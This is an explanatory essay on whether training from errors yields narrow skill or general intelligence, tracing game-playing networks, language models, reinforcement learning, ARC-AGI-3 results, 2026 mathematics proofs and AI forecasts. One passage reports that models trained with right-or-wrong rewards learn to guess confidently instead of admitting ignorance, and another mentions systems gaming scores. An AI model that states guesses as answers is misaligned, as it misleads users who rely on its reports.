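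TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro built at IBM in the early 1990s, used a network with one hidden layer and learned backgammon by playing against itself, until it played about as well as the best human players. The same approach worked less well on chess, Go and checkers. According to Mnih and colleagues, this led many to believe that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice lead players into positions they wouldn't have chosen. If so, the variety that training needs came from the game itself.

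For years afterwards, most games researchers thought neural networks were too slow and inaccurate to be useful. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, recalls that many master's theses by "stubborn students" had confirmed this. Mnih and colleagues, then at DeepMind, helped to change researchers' minds with their work on seven Atari games. They gave networks the screen pixels, the score and a list of possible actions, and used the same design and settings for every game. The networks beat all earlier programs on six games and an expert human player on three.

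The first AlphaGo began learning Go by imitating human experts, which Singh, in *A big step for AI*, called the one important caveat to its success. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and learned only from games against itself. For each position, its network predicted the winner and suggested moves. A search then used the network to look ahead, and usually found better moves. Training moved the network's suggestions toward the search's choices and its predictions toward the actual winners. If the network predicted 0.2 on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and the player won, the squared error was (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. A better network improved the search, which gave the network better examples to learn from.

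Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that after three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. It also rediscovered much of what people know about Go, though in a different order. People learn early about "ladders", capture sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

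AlphaZero used almost the same procedure for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. It lost none of its 100 chess games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, although it examined about 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million.

| System | What it learned | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron (1958) | Telling left-marked cards from right-marked ones | About 50 trials |
| Samuel's program (1959) | Checkers, better than its author | 8 to 10 hours of play |
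| TD-Gammon (1990s) | Backgammon, at the level of top players | 300,000 games, later 1.5 million |
| Atari networks (2013) | Seven video games, one network for each | 10 million frames per game |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Go, far above human level | 4.9 million games in 3 days; a larger version, 29 million in 40 days |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Chess, shogi and Go, one network for each | 44, 24 and 21 million games |

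Someone who played ten games of chess a day for 60 years would play about 219,000, so AlphaZero played roughly 200 lifetimes' worth.

The learning procedures became more general over these decades. Samuel's needed a list of checkers features, while AlphaZero's needed little more than the rules of each game. Plaat sees the history as a move from narrow intelligence toward "somewhat more general intelligence". But in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, so the copy that plays superhuman chess can't play Go.

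A training procedure can be general while everything it produces is narrow. Chollet's definition of intelligence separates the two. He calls a training procedure for games an "intelligent system" and the finished network for one game a "skill program". Only the training procedure acquires skills, so it is what to measure. AlphaZero's procedure would get some credit for learning three games, but all three are two-player board games with no hidden information, and a perfect simulator was available for each.

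### Small changes to familiar games

A trained network might still have learned something broader than the game it practiced. Researchers can test this by changing the game slightly and seeing how well the network plays without further practice.

In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained a standard type of network on Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. They then changed the game in ways that most people would adjust to quickly. In one version they moved the paddle up by a few pixels, and in another they put a wall in the middle of the screen, so that the player had to aim around it. They compared the network with their own program, the Schema Network, which learned rules of cause and effect, such as what happens when a ball hits a brick, and used them to plan.

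| Version of Breakout | Standard network | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|
| Paddle moved up | 0.6 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.6 | 35.2 |
| Bricks that reappear in random places | 6.8 | 21.4 |
| Three balls to juggle, no bricks | −39.4 | −0.1 |

The Schema Network scored 36.3 on the standard game, so moving the paddle did not lower its score. The other network seems to have learned which movements worked with the usual picture, without learning that the paddle controls the ball.

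The experiment has several weaknesses. Kansky and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they gave it a list of the objects on the screen. Giving the standard network similar information raised its score with the moved paddle to only 11.1, so the list explains little of the gap. More seriously, they reported no score for the standard network on unchanged Breakout, so we can't tell how far its score fell. They also trained it on just 200,000 frames, a fiftieth as many as the 2013 Atari networks had, and it may never have played well.

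A later study avoids the main problems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues tested networks trained on 200 million frames and compared their scores before and after each change to a game. Most of the changes made the games easier, so added difficulty couldn't explain a lower score. In Pong, for example, they froze the opponent's paddle whenever the ball was moving toward the network's side.

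This should have helped, but the scores fell. In ordinary Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, and earlier research had found that networks used the paddle's position to work out where the ball was. In training, the two almost always moved together, just as the second number was always double the first in the delta-rule example. A network that relied on the paddle instead of the ball would make very few errors, so training would do little to correct it.

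Blüml and colleagues also recruited more than 120 people, gave each 10 to 15 minutes to learn one of 15 games, and then tested them on the original and a changed version. People scored higher on the changed version of 13 games and lower on two, including Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had a new layout. IMPALA, the best of the standard networks, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15, though it still averaged above expert human level across a larger set of changed games. The networks generally did worse on changes that helped people, which is good evidence that they had learned something narrower than the game.

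### What unlimited practice can buy

These results fit Chollet's argument that a developer can raise a system's performance through unlimited practice, which any simulated game can supply. One of his examples is OpenAI Five, which learned the team video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top professionals. OpenAI called it a "step towards advanced AI systems". It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found within days how to beat it reliably. Its practice had covered the kinds of games it played against itself, and people played differently.

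Chollet goes further, arguing that reaching superhuman skill with unlimited data "does not bring us any closer" to general AI. This seems too strong. TD-Gammon played only backgammon, and its skill was a poor sign of general intelligence. But Mnih and colleagues took it as the starting point for their Atari networks, so its method helped to produce a somewhat broader one that worked on seven different video games.

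A common objection is that people needed vast experience too. The participants in the Atari study learned in a quarter of an hour, but they had already spent years watching objects move and collide. Their brains had also evolved over hundreds of millions of years, in animals whose survival depended on how well they dealt with the world, whereas a network starts with random weights. If we count evolution as part of our training, 45,000 years looks short by comparison.

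Chollet accepts that people are born with some knowledge. He lists four kinds, about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry, and says that a fair test should give machines the same start. But he thinks people inherit only a little, because evolution works slowly and can record only features of the world that stay the same over very long periods. The size of the human genome supports this. It holds roughly 750 megabytes (about three billion letters of two bits each), and most of that has nothing to do with the brain. This is too little to store practised responses to many specific situations, and video games such as Breakout are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them.

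This answers only part of the objection, because evolution also gave us ways of learning. Chollet doesn't subtract these when measuring a person's intelligence, because they are what he means by intelligence. A machine's training may likewise improve how it learns, so it isn't obvious which part to count as experience and which as building the learner. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (2022) identifies a similar difficulty. Comparing two learners means deciding how much weight to give inborn structure and earlier experience, and we can't expect a learner with no inborn structure to learn faster than one that has it.

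The objection does show that it is unfair to compare a new network with an adult by counting games. Even for Go, Silver and colleagues note that human knowledge came from millions of games over thousands of years, and a modern player inherits it from books and teachers. But the objection doesn't make the trained networks any less narrow. People can play Pong against a motionless opponent, however much practice we attribute to them.

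Someone could also reject Chollet's definition and still accept the argument about practice. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, questions whether intelligence is only efficiency in acquiring skills but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. On either view, a score achieved through unlimited practice is weak evidence of that efficiency.

Evolution also suggests that learning from failure can produce something broader. It produced people by trial and error, without foresight. But the failures involved finding food, escaping predators, raising children and dealing with rivals in many changing environments, a variety that a network playing only Breakout never encounters.

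### Two readings of AlphaGo Zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, and Robin Hanson, an economist, agreed on what AlphaGo Zero had done but drew opposite conclusions from it about general intelligence. They had been arguing for years about whether a single AI project might suddenly pull far ahead of everyone else, which they called "foom". Yudkowsky thought a better basic design could be enough to make this happen. Hanson thought broad ability depends on a great deal of detailed knowledge and many specialized parts, which no single team could build quickly.

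Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. As Yudkowsky understood Hanson's view, the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries should have been hard to replace. DeepMind discarded all of it, simplified the design, and got a stronger player. In about two years, Go programs went from never seriously challenging a professional to playing far above human level. Yudkowsky said that AlphaGo Zero clearly wasn't a general AI, but he thought that if progress in broad abilities had to be slow and piecemeal, even narrow progress shouldn't look like this.

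Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools with superhuman abilities. Computers sort lists and fit lines to data far better than people do, and these methods work on problems of every kind, but all such tools together had not come close to general intelligence. AlphaGo Zero was one more such tool, and it gave little evidence about whether a handful of them would ever be enough. Most useful software combines simple tools in complicated ways, and Hanson expected a machine with broad abilities to be complicated too.

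Yudkowsky and Hanson mainly disagreed about how surprising AlphaGo Zero's success would be if Hanson was right. Suppose someone thinks their two views are equally likely, and that AlphaGo Zero had an 80% chance of succeeding if Yudkowsky was right. If they think it had only a 20% chance if Hanson was right, its success should make them 80% confident in Yudkowsky's view. If they put that chance at 70%, their confidence should rise only from 50% to 53%. These numbers are made up, but Hanson's reply amounts to a case for the 70% figure over the 20% one, because his view had always allowed for powerful tools in limited areas.

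Hanson seems right about breadth, because Go has fixed rules, a clear winner and a perfect simulator, and most of the economy has none of these. In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), Silver and Hassabis described a long-standing ambition narrower than general intelligence, which was to reach superhuman performance in the hardest domains without human input. But Yudkowsky has a point about human knowledge. Anyone who had expected centuries of Go expertise to be essential should have changed their mind and become a little less sure that accumulated expertise is essential elsewhere.

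Yudkowsky thought Hanson's side now needed a new assumption, that the real world contains many facts that are hard to learn even for a machine that can do centuries of human-style learning in three days. He wanted people to write this assumption down and watch for evidence against it. Hanson expected researchers to find additional simple tools, none of which would be the last one needed, and estimated that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries. He thought the best evidence would be the complexity of actual systems with broad abilities, once such systems existed. One reader who leaned toward Hanson's view said that a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex would change their mind.

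A few years later the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo reread Yudkowsky's post and commented that much of it also applied to the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. These models had a very simple design and used a lot of computing power, and they beat many specialized programs without extra training for each task.

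## When learning from errors produces broad ability

GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned through backpropagation, like the networks that played Atari games and Go. But the language models had to predict the next piece of text on web pages and in books. People write about nearly everything, so getting better at this one task can require many kinds of skill.

### One error signal, many skills

A language model reads some text and gives every word it knows a probability of coming next. (Real models work with pieces of words, but whole words make simpler examples.) Scaling laws describe the average loss over many texts. For a single word, the loss is

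$$L = -\ln p$$

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Take the text "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", an example from Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review, and suppose the next word is "deserved":

$$p = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; L = 3.00$$

$$p = 0.50 \;\Rightarrow\; L = 0.69$$

The correction works much like the delta rule. The network gives each word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The error for each score is the target minus the probability, and the target is 1 for the word that came next and 0 for every other word. Suppose the next word was "deserved", and the network gave it 5%, "expected" 30% and "grapes" almost nothing. The errors are then 0.95, −0.30 and almost zero. The update raises the score for "deserved" a lot, lowers the score for "expected" somewhat, and leaves the score for "grapes" about where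 it was.

Different texts call for different skills:

| Text so far | Next word | What helps to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | are | Grammar: the verb goes with "keys" |
| The capital of Australia is | Canberra | A fact |
| 4,417 + 2,625 = | 7,042 | Arithmetic |
| Anna left her keys in the drawer. While she was out, Ben moved them to the shelf. She came home and looked for them in the | drawer | Working out what Anna believes |

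A program that only counted which words tend to follow "cabinet" would often get the first line wrong. Memorizing sums won't help much with the third, because there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers. A model that can add will have a lower loss on such texts than one that can't.

Training won't necessarily produce the skill, since a shortcut can also lower the loss. Mitchell describes a network that learned to classify photographs of skin lesions very accurately, partly by detecting rulers in them, because doctors had more often photographed malignant lesions next to a ruler. Text contains many similar shortcuts, but it is varied enough that a shortcut that works on one page often fails on another, producing an error that training can correct.

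Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that a network trained to predict text accurately is learning a model of the world, including people's hopes and motivations. In 2022, Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, however long it trained. Mitchell sides more with LeCun and Browning, partly because people actively seek out information, while a model in training predicts whatever text comes next. Sutskever gives a reason why a model of the world would help a network predict text, but researchers still have to test how much of one a network has learned. LeCun and Browning's claim is hard to test on current systems because developers now also train them on images and rewards.

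### GPT-3 and learning from the prompt

Before GPT-3, developers who wanted a language model to do a new task usually trained it further on thousands of examples of that task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI instead put a few examples in the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers, and left the model's weights unchanged.

With no examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got 77% of two-digit additions right. With examples, it got all of them right, along with 80% of three-digit additions but only 9% of five-digit ones. The researchers searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found 17, so memory can't explain most of the correct answers. GPT-3's mistakes often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it had learned part of a procedure. A version with about a thirteenth as many weights got two-digit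 additions right only about half the time.

Learning from errors in predicting text can produce a network that learns from new examples without further changes to its weights, because many documents repeat a pattern. Someone who reads three lines of a French vocabulary list knows roughly what the fourth will look like, even if the words are new. Picking up such patterns from the text lowers the network's prediction error, which training is designed to reduce.

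GPT-3 was a turning point because one network could do many tasks that earlier researchers would have trained separate networks for. AlphaZero, for example, needed a separately trained copy for each board game. GPT-3 could switch from arithmetic to translation when the user changed the prompt, although it did many of these tasks badly.

There were limits to what models could learn from the prompt. In each ARC puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid in a pair into the other. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), models trained only to predict text still did poorly on the first set of these puzzles in March 2026, though people solve one in about 30 seconds. Scores rose after developers trained models to write out long chains of reasoning, starting with OpenAI's o1 and o3.

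### Rewards for answers a computer can check

Developers train this kind of reasoning mainly by reinforcement learning. They give a model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as sums with known results or programs that must pass tests. The model tries each problem several times. The training software then raises the probability of what the model wrote in successful attempts and lowers the probability of what it wrote in failed ones.

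In one common method, the size of the change to the model depends on the attempt's reward minus the average reward for that problem. Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If the model checked its work in the successful attempts, it will do so more often after training, which could help with other problems too.

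If all eight attempts fail, the average and every difference are 0, so the model learns nothing from the problem. It is therefore unclear whether this training can teach a model to do anything it couldn't already do occasionally.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving each version up to hundreds of attempts per problem. An invented example illustrates what they were looking for. Before training, a model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%. After training, it solves A in 90% and never solves B. With one attempt per problem, the trained version does far better, but with 500 attempts, the original has a 99% chance of solving B.

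They found roughly this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models solved more problems when allowed many attempts. The researchers concluded that the training they studied mostly made existing abilities more reliable, and could even narrow the range of problems a model can solve.

One reply is that some of the original models' successes were luck. In one of the competitions Yue and colleagues used, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of hitting the right one. They had read some of the successful reasoning to guard against this. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) went further, counting an attempt as a success only if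 the answer was correct and another model judged the reasoning correct too. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the original however many attempts each was allowed.

Another reply is that the training was too short and too uniform. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. It learned to solve some puzzles that the original model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest on tasks where the original had been weak. On some mathematics tests, where it had been strong, the researchers saw the same narrowing as Yue and colleagues.

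Whether training gives a model new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable seems to depend on how long the training lasts and how varied the problems are. The distinction also matters less when the improvement is very large. If training raises a model's chance of finding a certain proof from one in a trillion trillion attempts to one in a hundred, the model has in practice gained an ability, even if we could also describe the change as greater reliability.

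*ARC-AGI-3* argues that these reasoning models work well only when they have already seen enough text about the subject and there is an exact way to check their answers. By contrast, it describes human reasoning as not bound by knowledge of a subject. That seems overstated, because people also reason better about things they know. But people do learn useful skills in jobs where nobody can give them an exact score.

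### Learning that lasts

People use the word "learning" for at least three things that AI systems do with their errors.

| Kind of learning | What changes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The weights | Until developers train the model again |
| Learning within a conversation | The text the model can read | Until the conversation ends |
| Lasting learning on the job | The weights or a store of notes | From one task to later ones |

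If a user tells a model that its answer is wrong, the correction becomes part of the text the model reads, and its next answer is often better. The model's weights don't change, so this isn't error-driven learning in the strict sense. It is still more than a thermostat does when it turns on the heating, because the model may now answer the same question differently. But a new conversation starts without the correction.

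A new employee also makes mistakes and gets corrected, but after six months they know which customers complain, which forms go unread, and how quickly the boss expects work. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a leading model's weights do not change after its developer releases it. When a chatbot seems to remember a user, it is looking up notes about earlier chats in a separate database. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* reports that the resulting systems are often no better on day 500 than on day one, even if they have accumulated logs and documents.

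One reason is that new learning can damage old learning. In the delta-rule example, the program learned weights of 0.2 and 0.4, which turned the input (1, 2) into the correct answer, 1. Suppose it now trains only on the input (3, 1), with a target of 3. Its weights settle at 0.8 and 0.6, which give the right answer for (3, 1) but change its answer for (1, 2) from 1 to 2. If it kept practising both examples, it would find weights of 1 and 0, which get both right. For a large model, that would mean continually repeating a lot of old material.

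Companies also have practical reasons to freeze the weights. *Transformer* notes that if every user could change a model, some would teach it to be racist. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says that developers now test a model for safety and then release it unchanged. If the model kept learning after release, the test results would soon be out of date.

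Some people think better notes will be enough. *When Memories Get Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that notes would become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 as models got better at writing and searching them. Another post there, *Are we in a continual learning overhang?*, argues that methods for updating a model's weights while it is in use may be closer than most people assume, and that general intelligence could arrive sooner if these methods work at scale.

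Notes work well for facts, such as a client's dislike of fast cuts in a video. They may work less well for judgement that is hard to put into words, like knowing when a scene has gone on too long. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued since 2025 that this gap limits what models can do at work. In late November 2026, he still described them as lacking basic learning abilities (Patel, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). AI systems therefore still had little lasting learning at that point beyond what they could keep in notes.

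### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the ARC puzzles, probably comes closest to testing how efficiently a system learns something new. It is a set of small video games, each played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and nothing moves until they do. There are no instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it, and then use what they learned in harder levels. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and kept most of the games private so that developers couldn't train on them.

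The foundation tested 486 members of the public, who had never seen the games. Ten people tried each game, and those who finished one typically took about eight minutes. The designers kept a game only if at least two of the ten completed every level. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all.

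For each level, the score compares the number of actions that a fairly efficient person needed, *h*, with the number that the AI needed, *a*:

$$\text{score} = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

If the person needed 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. The formula limits how much credit an AI can earn for being faster than people, and later levels count more than early ones. In a game with five levels, a system that finished only the first would get at most 1/15 of the points, or about 7%. In March 2026, the leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%, so they usually failed the first level, which is meant as a tutorial.

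Scores then rose very quickly.

| Model | Date | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | 97.7% |

The September scores are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the highest November scores are from ARC Prize's *Results* page. That page doesn't list the setup used, but 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 can't be its standard score. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported the standard November scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

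The two setups differ in what a model can remember between moves. The standard setup discards the model's private reasoning after each action and keeps only the notes it writes in its visible reply. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) criticized the standard setup because GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again on every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarize the history when it grew too long, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on those games.

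OpenAI sells these models, so it had an interest in a setup that suited them, but its complaint is reasonable because the human testers kept their memories between moves. The adapted setup also gives the model no hints about the games, unlike software that researchers write for particular games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one such program, which raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another.

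ARC Prize still reports both scores, and thinks a future general intelligence should be able to manage with its own notes. The gap between the two scores roughly shows how much a model loses when it can keep only its notes. For GPT-6 Astra, this was more than a third of the score in September. But keeping the reasoning helps only until the game ends. Neither setup changes the weights, so ARC-AGI-3 measures learning within a session and doesn't test whether a system is better at its job a month later.

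The results are better evidence of general ability than a win at chess or Go, because the games were private and practice was limited, two of Chollet's conditions for a fair test. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that even an AI that solved the games would need many more actions than people, and has acknowledged it was wrong. The model wrote itself a shorthand for the objects in a game and the rules they followed, which looks more like working out how a game works than trying moves at random.

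High scores also call for caution because developers had months to train models on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that this probably happened with the earlier ARC puzzles, since Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour numbering in its reasoning although nobody had given it the numbering. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. This shows that a system built for the competition can get a fairly high score, which makes a high score weaker evidence than it seemed in March.

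Success on the older puzzles did not automatically carry over to the games. In November, a model called Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on the first ARC test and 81.7% on the second, but only 2.55% on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

ARC Prize called GPT-6 Astra's results meaningful progress towards generalization but didn't call the model a general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and clear endings. Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, was impressed and mostly agreed (*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). He thought the key question was how robust the ability was, and expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

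### The mathematics of 2026

Models improved even more at mathematics. Patel recalls that they couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve problems from a high-school competition in 2024. They won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In 2026, an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. It proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid.

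On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

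Sceptics can't explain these proofs by saying that models remembered the answers, because nobody had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before. By contrast, Mitchell notes that OpenAI's GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming questions published before its training ended and much worse on later ones, which suggests that it remembered many of the answers.

A machine may be able to excel at mathematics without general intelligence, as machines already do at chess. Proof suits reinforcement learning because a checker can grade any number of attempts without a person. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that current systems are starting to automate proof but have shown very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions or found new fields. Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), argues that if Ord is right, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem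 without those abilities, so a system can achieve a great deal without them.

Both points seem correct, and together they make a famous proof weaker evidence of general intelligence than most people would have guessed in 2020. The number of proofs doesn't change that conclusion much. OpenAI has released hundreds of results, but they are far from independent if one method produced them all.

However, Deep Blue's chips could only play chess, while the models behind these proofs can do many other things. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. It also learned unfamiliar games. Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. This breadth is better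 evidence of progress toward general intelligence than the difficulty of any one proof, although a computer can check most of this work.

Results are less impressive on other tasks. Patel says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) that, among the questions GPT-6.2 Astra didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 59% instead of declining to answer.

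The way developers reward models may explain some of this. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0, so training encourages guessing. If a wrong answer scored -1, guessing would raise the average score only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right. Guessing is avoidable, since Artificial Analysis found that Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on only 4% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

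Chen and colleagues think a system can give false answers and still have general intelligence, because people also misremember things and state them confidently. One reader of Daily Nous replied that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly which subjects they know little about. This matters especially for lasting learning, because someone who knows what they don't know can go and find it out.

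### An era of experience?

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI would have to learn from more than human data. A system that imitates people can't easily do much better than they do, and good new text is running out. They expected future systems to learn mainly from their own actions, over months or years, with rewards from the world. A health assistant, for example, might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep instead of a person's opinion of its advice.

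Their main example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. In 2026, practice with automatic checking led to mathematical results that no human had reached, which supports this part of their argument.

The idea of a system that keeps learning for years has less support so far. A proof checker can grade thousands of attempts in an hour, but a company that wants an AI to learn how to launch products may wait a year to see how one launch went. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that collecting knowledge of a field and building ways to check answers is expensive, so automating each field will depend on investment in it. If that is right, learning from errors will produce systems that are very capable in many fields, but only after people have done this work for each one.

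Patel made a similar criticism in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Laboratories were spending heavily to train particular skills into models, which Patel argued would make little sense if a system that learned like a human was close, because such a system would pick up the skills at work.

### Two forecasts

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he wrote that AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was an important reason for this new forecast.

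He changed his mind about what narrow ability can produce, not about whether models can learn on the job. He still considers GPT-6 narrow. Mathematicians mostly want to understand things, so a long list of settled conjectures gives them only part of what they want. AI companies mainly want training methods that work, whether or not anyone understands why, so testing thousands of ideas and keeping the ones that help would be enormously valuable to them. If AI can do this, it might find the missing learning methods itself. Progress in mathematics is then a sign that AI research will soon speed up, which would help researchers develop general intelligence.

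Patel also cites a study by METR, which evaluates AI systems. After three months inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year before, and that the company's use of AI probably caused most of the speedup.

One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that the hard part of AI research is deciding what to measure, since a system can raise almost any score by gaming it. Patel answered that there are good measures of general progress, such as the loss on text that a model hasn't seen, or how quickly it masters a new video game. He also argued that better learning methods tend to spread. For example, researchers invented the Transformer for translation, and it also worked for images. This is a good reply for learning methods, but it is less convincing for skills that depend on data nobody has collected.

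Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. He gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion Patel published a week after the Riemann proof. He put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would make AI more competent than any human expert at about 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, put the chance above 50%.

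Erdil says the main disagreement is about a feedback loop in which better AI finds more efficient ways to use a roughly fixed supply of chips and human data, which produces still better AI. Suppose each round of improvement makes possible another round r times as large. If r is 0.5, all the rounds together add up to only twice the first one. If r is 1.2, the tenth round is about five times as large as the first, and the improvements keep growing until something else runs out. Erdil doesn't think there is enough evidence to be confident that the loop would continue for long.

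An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would show that AI can solve very hard problems when they are well defined, but it would be little evidence about r. Patel and Erdil can therefore agree about the mathematics while their forecasts differ by a decade. Erdil still expects considerable progress soon, including AI that by the end of 2027 can beat any video game on Steam, a large online store, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

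## What a balancing robot shows

A robot has already run a half-marathon faster than any person, which makes folding laundry by the end of 2027 sound like a modest goal. Robots used to be known for falling over, so one that can run seems to have gained something that animals have and computers lack. How much it has gained depends on what it has to work out to stay upright, which for steady running is less than most people would guess.

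### Why a fall speeds up

A standing robot is an inverted pendulum, a heavy weight on top of a small support, like a broom on a fingertip. Engineers often simplify it to a single weight that stays at a constant height. Caron (2026), in *Koopman DCM*, gives the usual equation for this model:

$$\ddot{c} = \omega^2 (c - z), \qquad \omega = \sqrt{g/h}$$

Here c is the horizontal position of the robot's centre of mass, and c with two dots is its acceleration. The point z is where the feet, in effect, push on the ground. The strength of gravity, g, is 9.81 metres per second squared, and h is the height of the centre of mass. If the centre of mass is directly above z, it doesn't accelerate. If it is slightly ahead of z, it accelerates forward, which takes it further ahead and makes it accelerate more.

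A robot can stop this by pressing with its toes, which moves z forward, or by taking a step. Which one it needs depends on its speed as well as its position, and engineers combine the two in the capture point:

$$\xi = c + \frac{\dot{c}}{\omega}$$

The capture point is where the robot would have to push to stop. If the centre of mass is one metre up, ω is about 3.13 per second. A robot that drifts forward at 0.3 metres per second has a capture point about 10 cm ahead of its centre of mass. If its toes reach 12 cm ahead, it can stop without stepping. At 0.5 metres per second the capture point is 16 cm ahead, beyond the toes, so it has to step.

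If the robot does nothing, the gap between the capture point and z grows exponentially. At a height of one metre, it doubles about every 0.22 seconds, so a gap of 1 cm becomes 32 cm in 1.1 seconds. The robot needs only a tiny correction if it acts quickly, but a correction made a second late is probably useless. Shorter objects fall faster, which is why a pencil is harder to balance than a broom. At a height of 25 cm, the gap doubles in 0.11 seconds.

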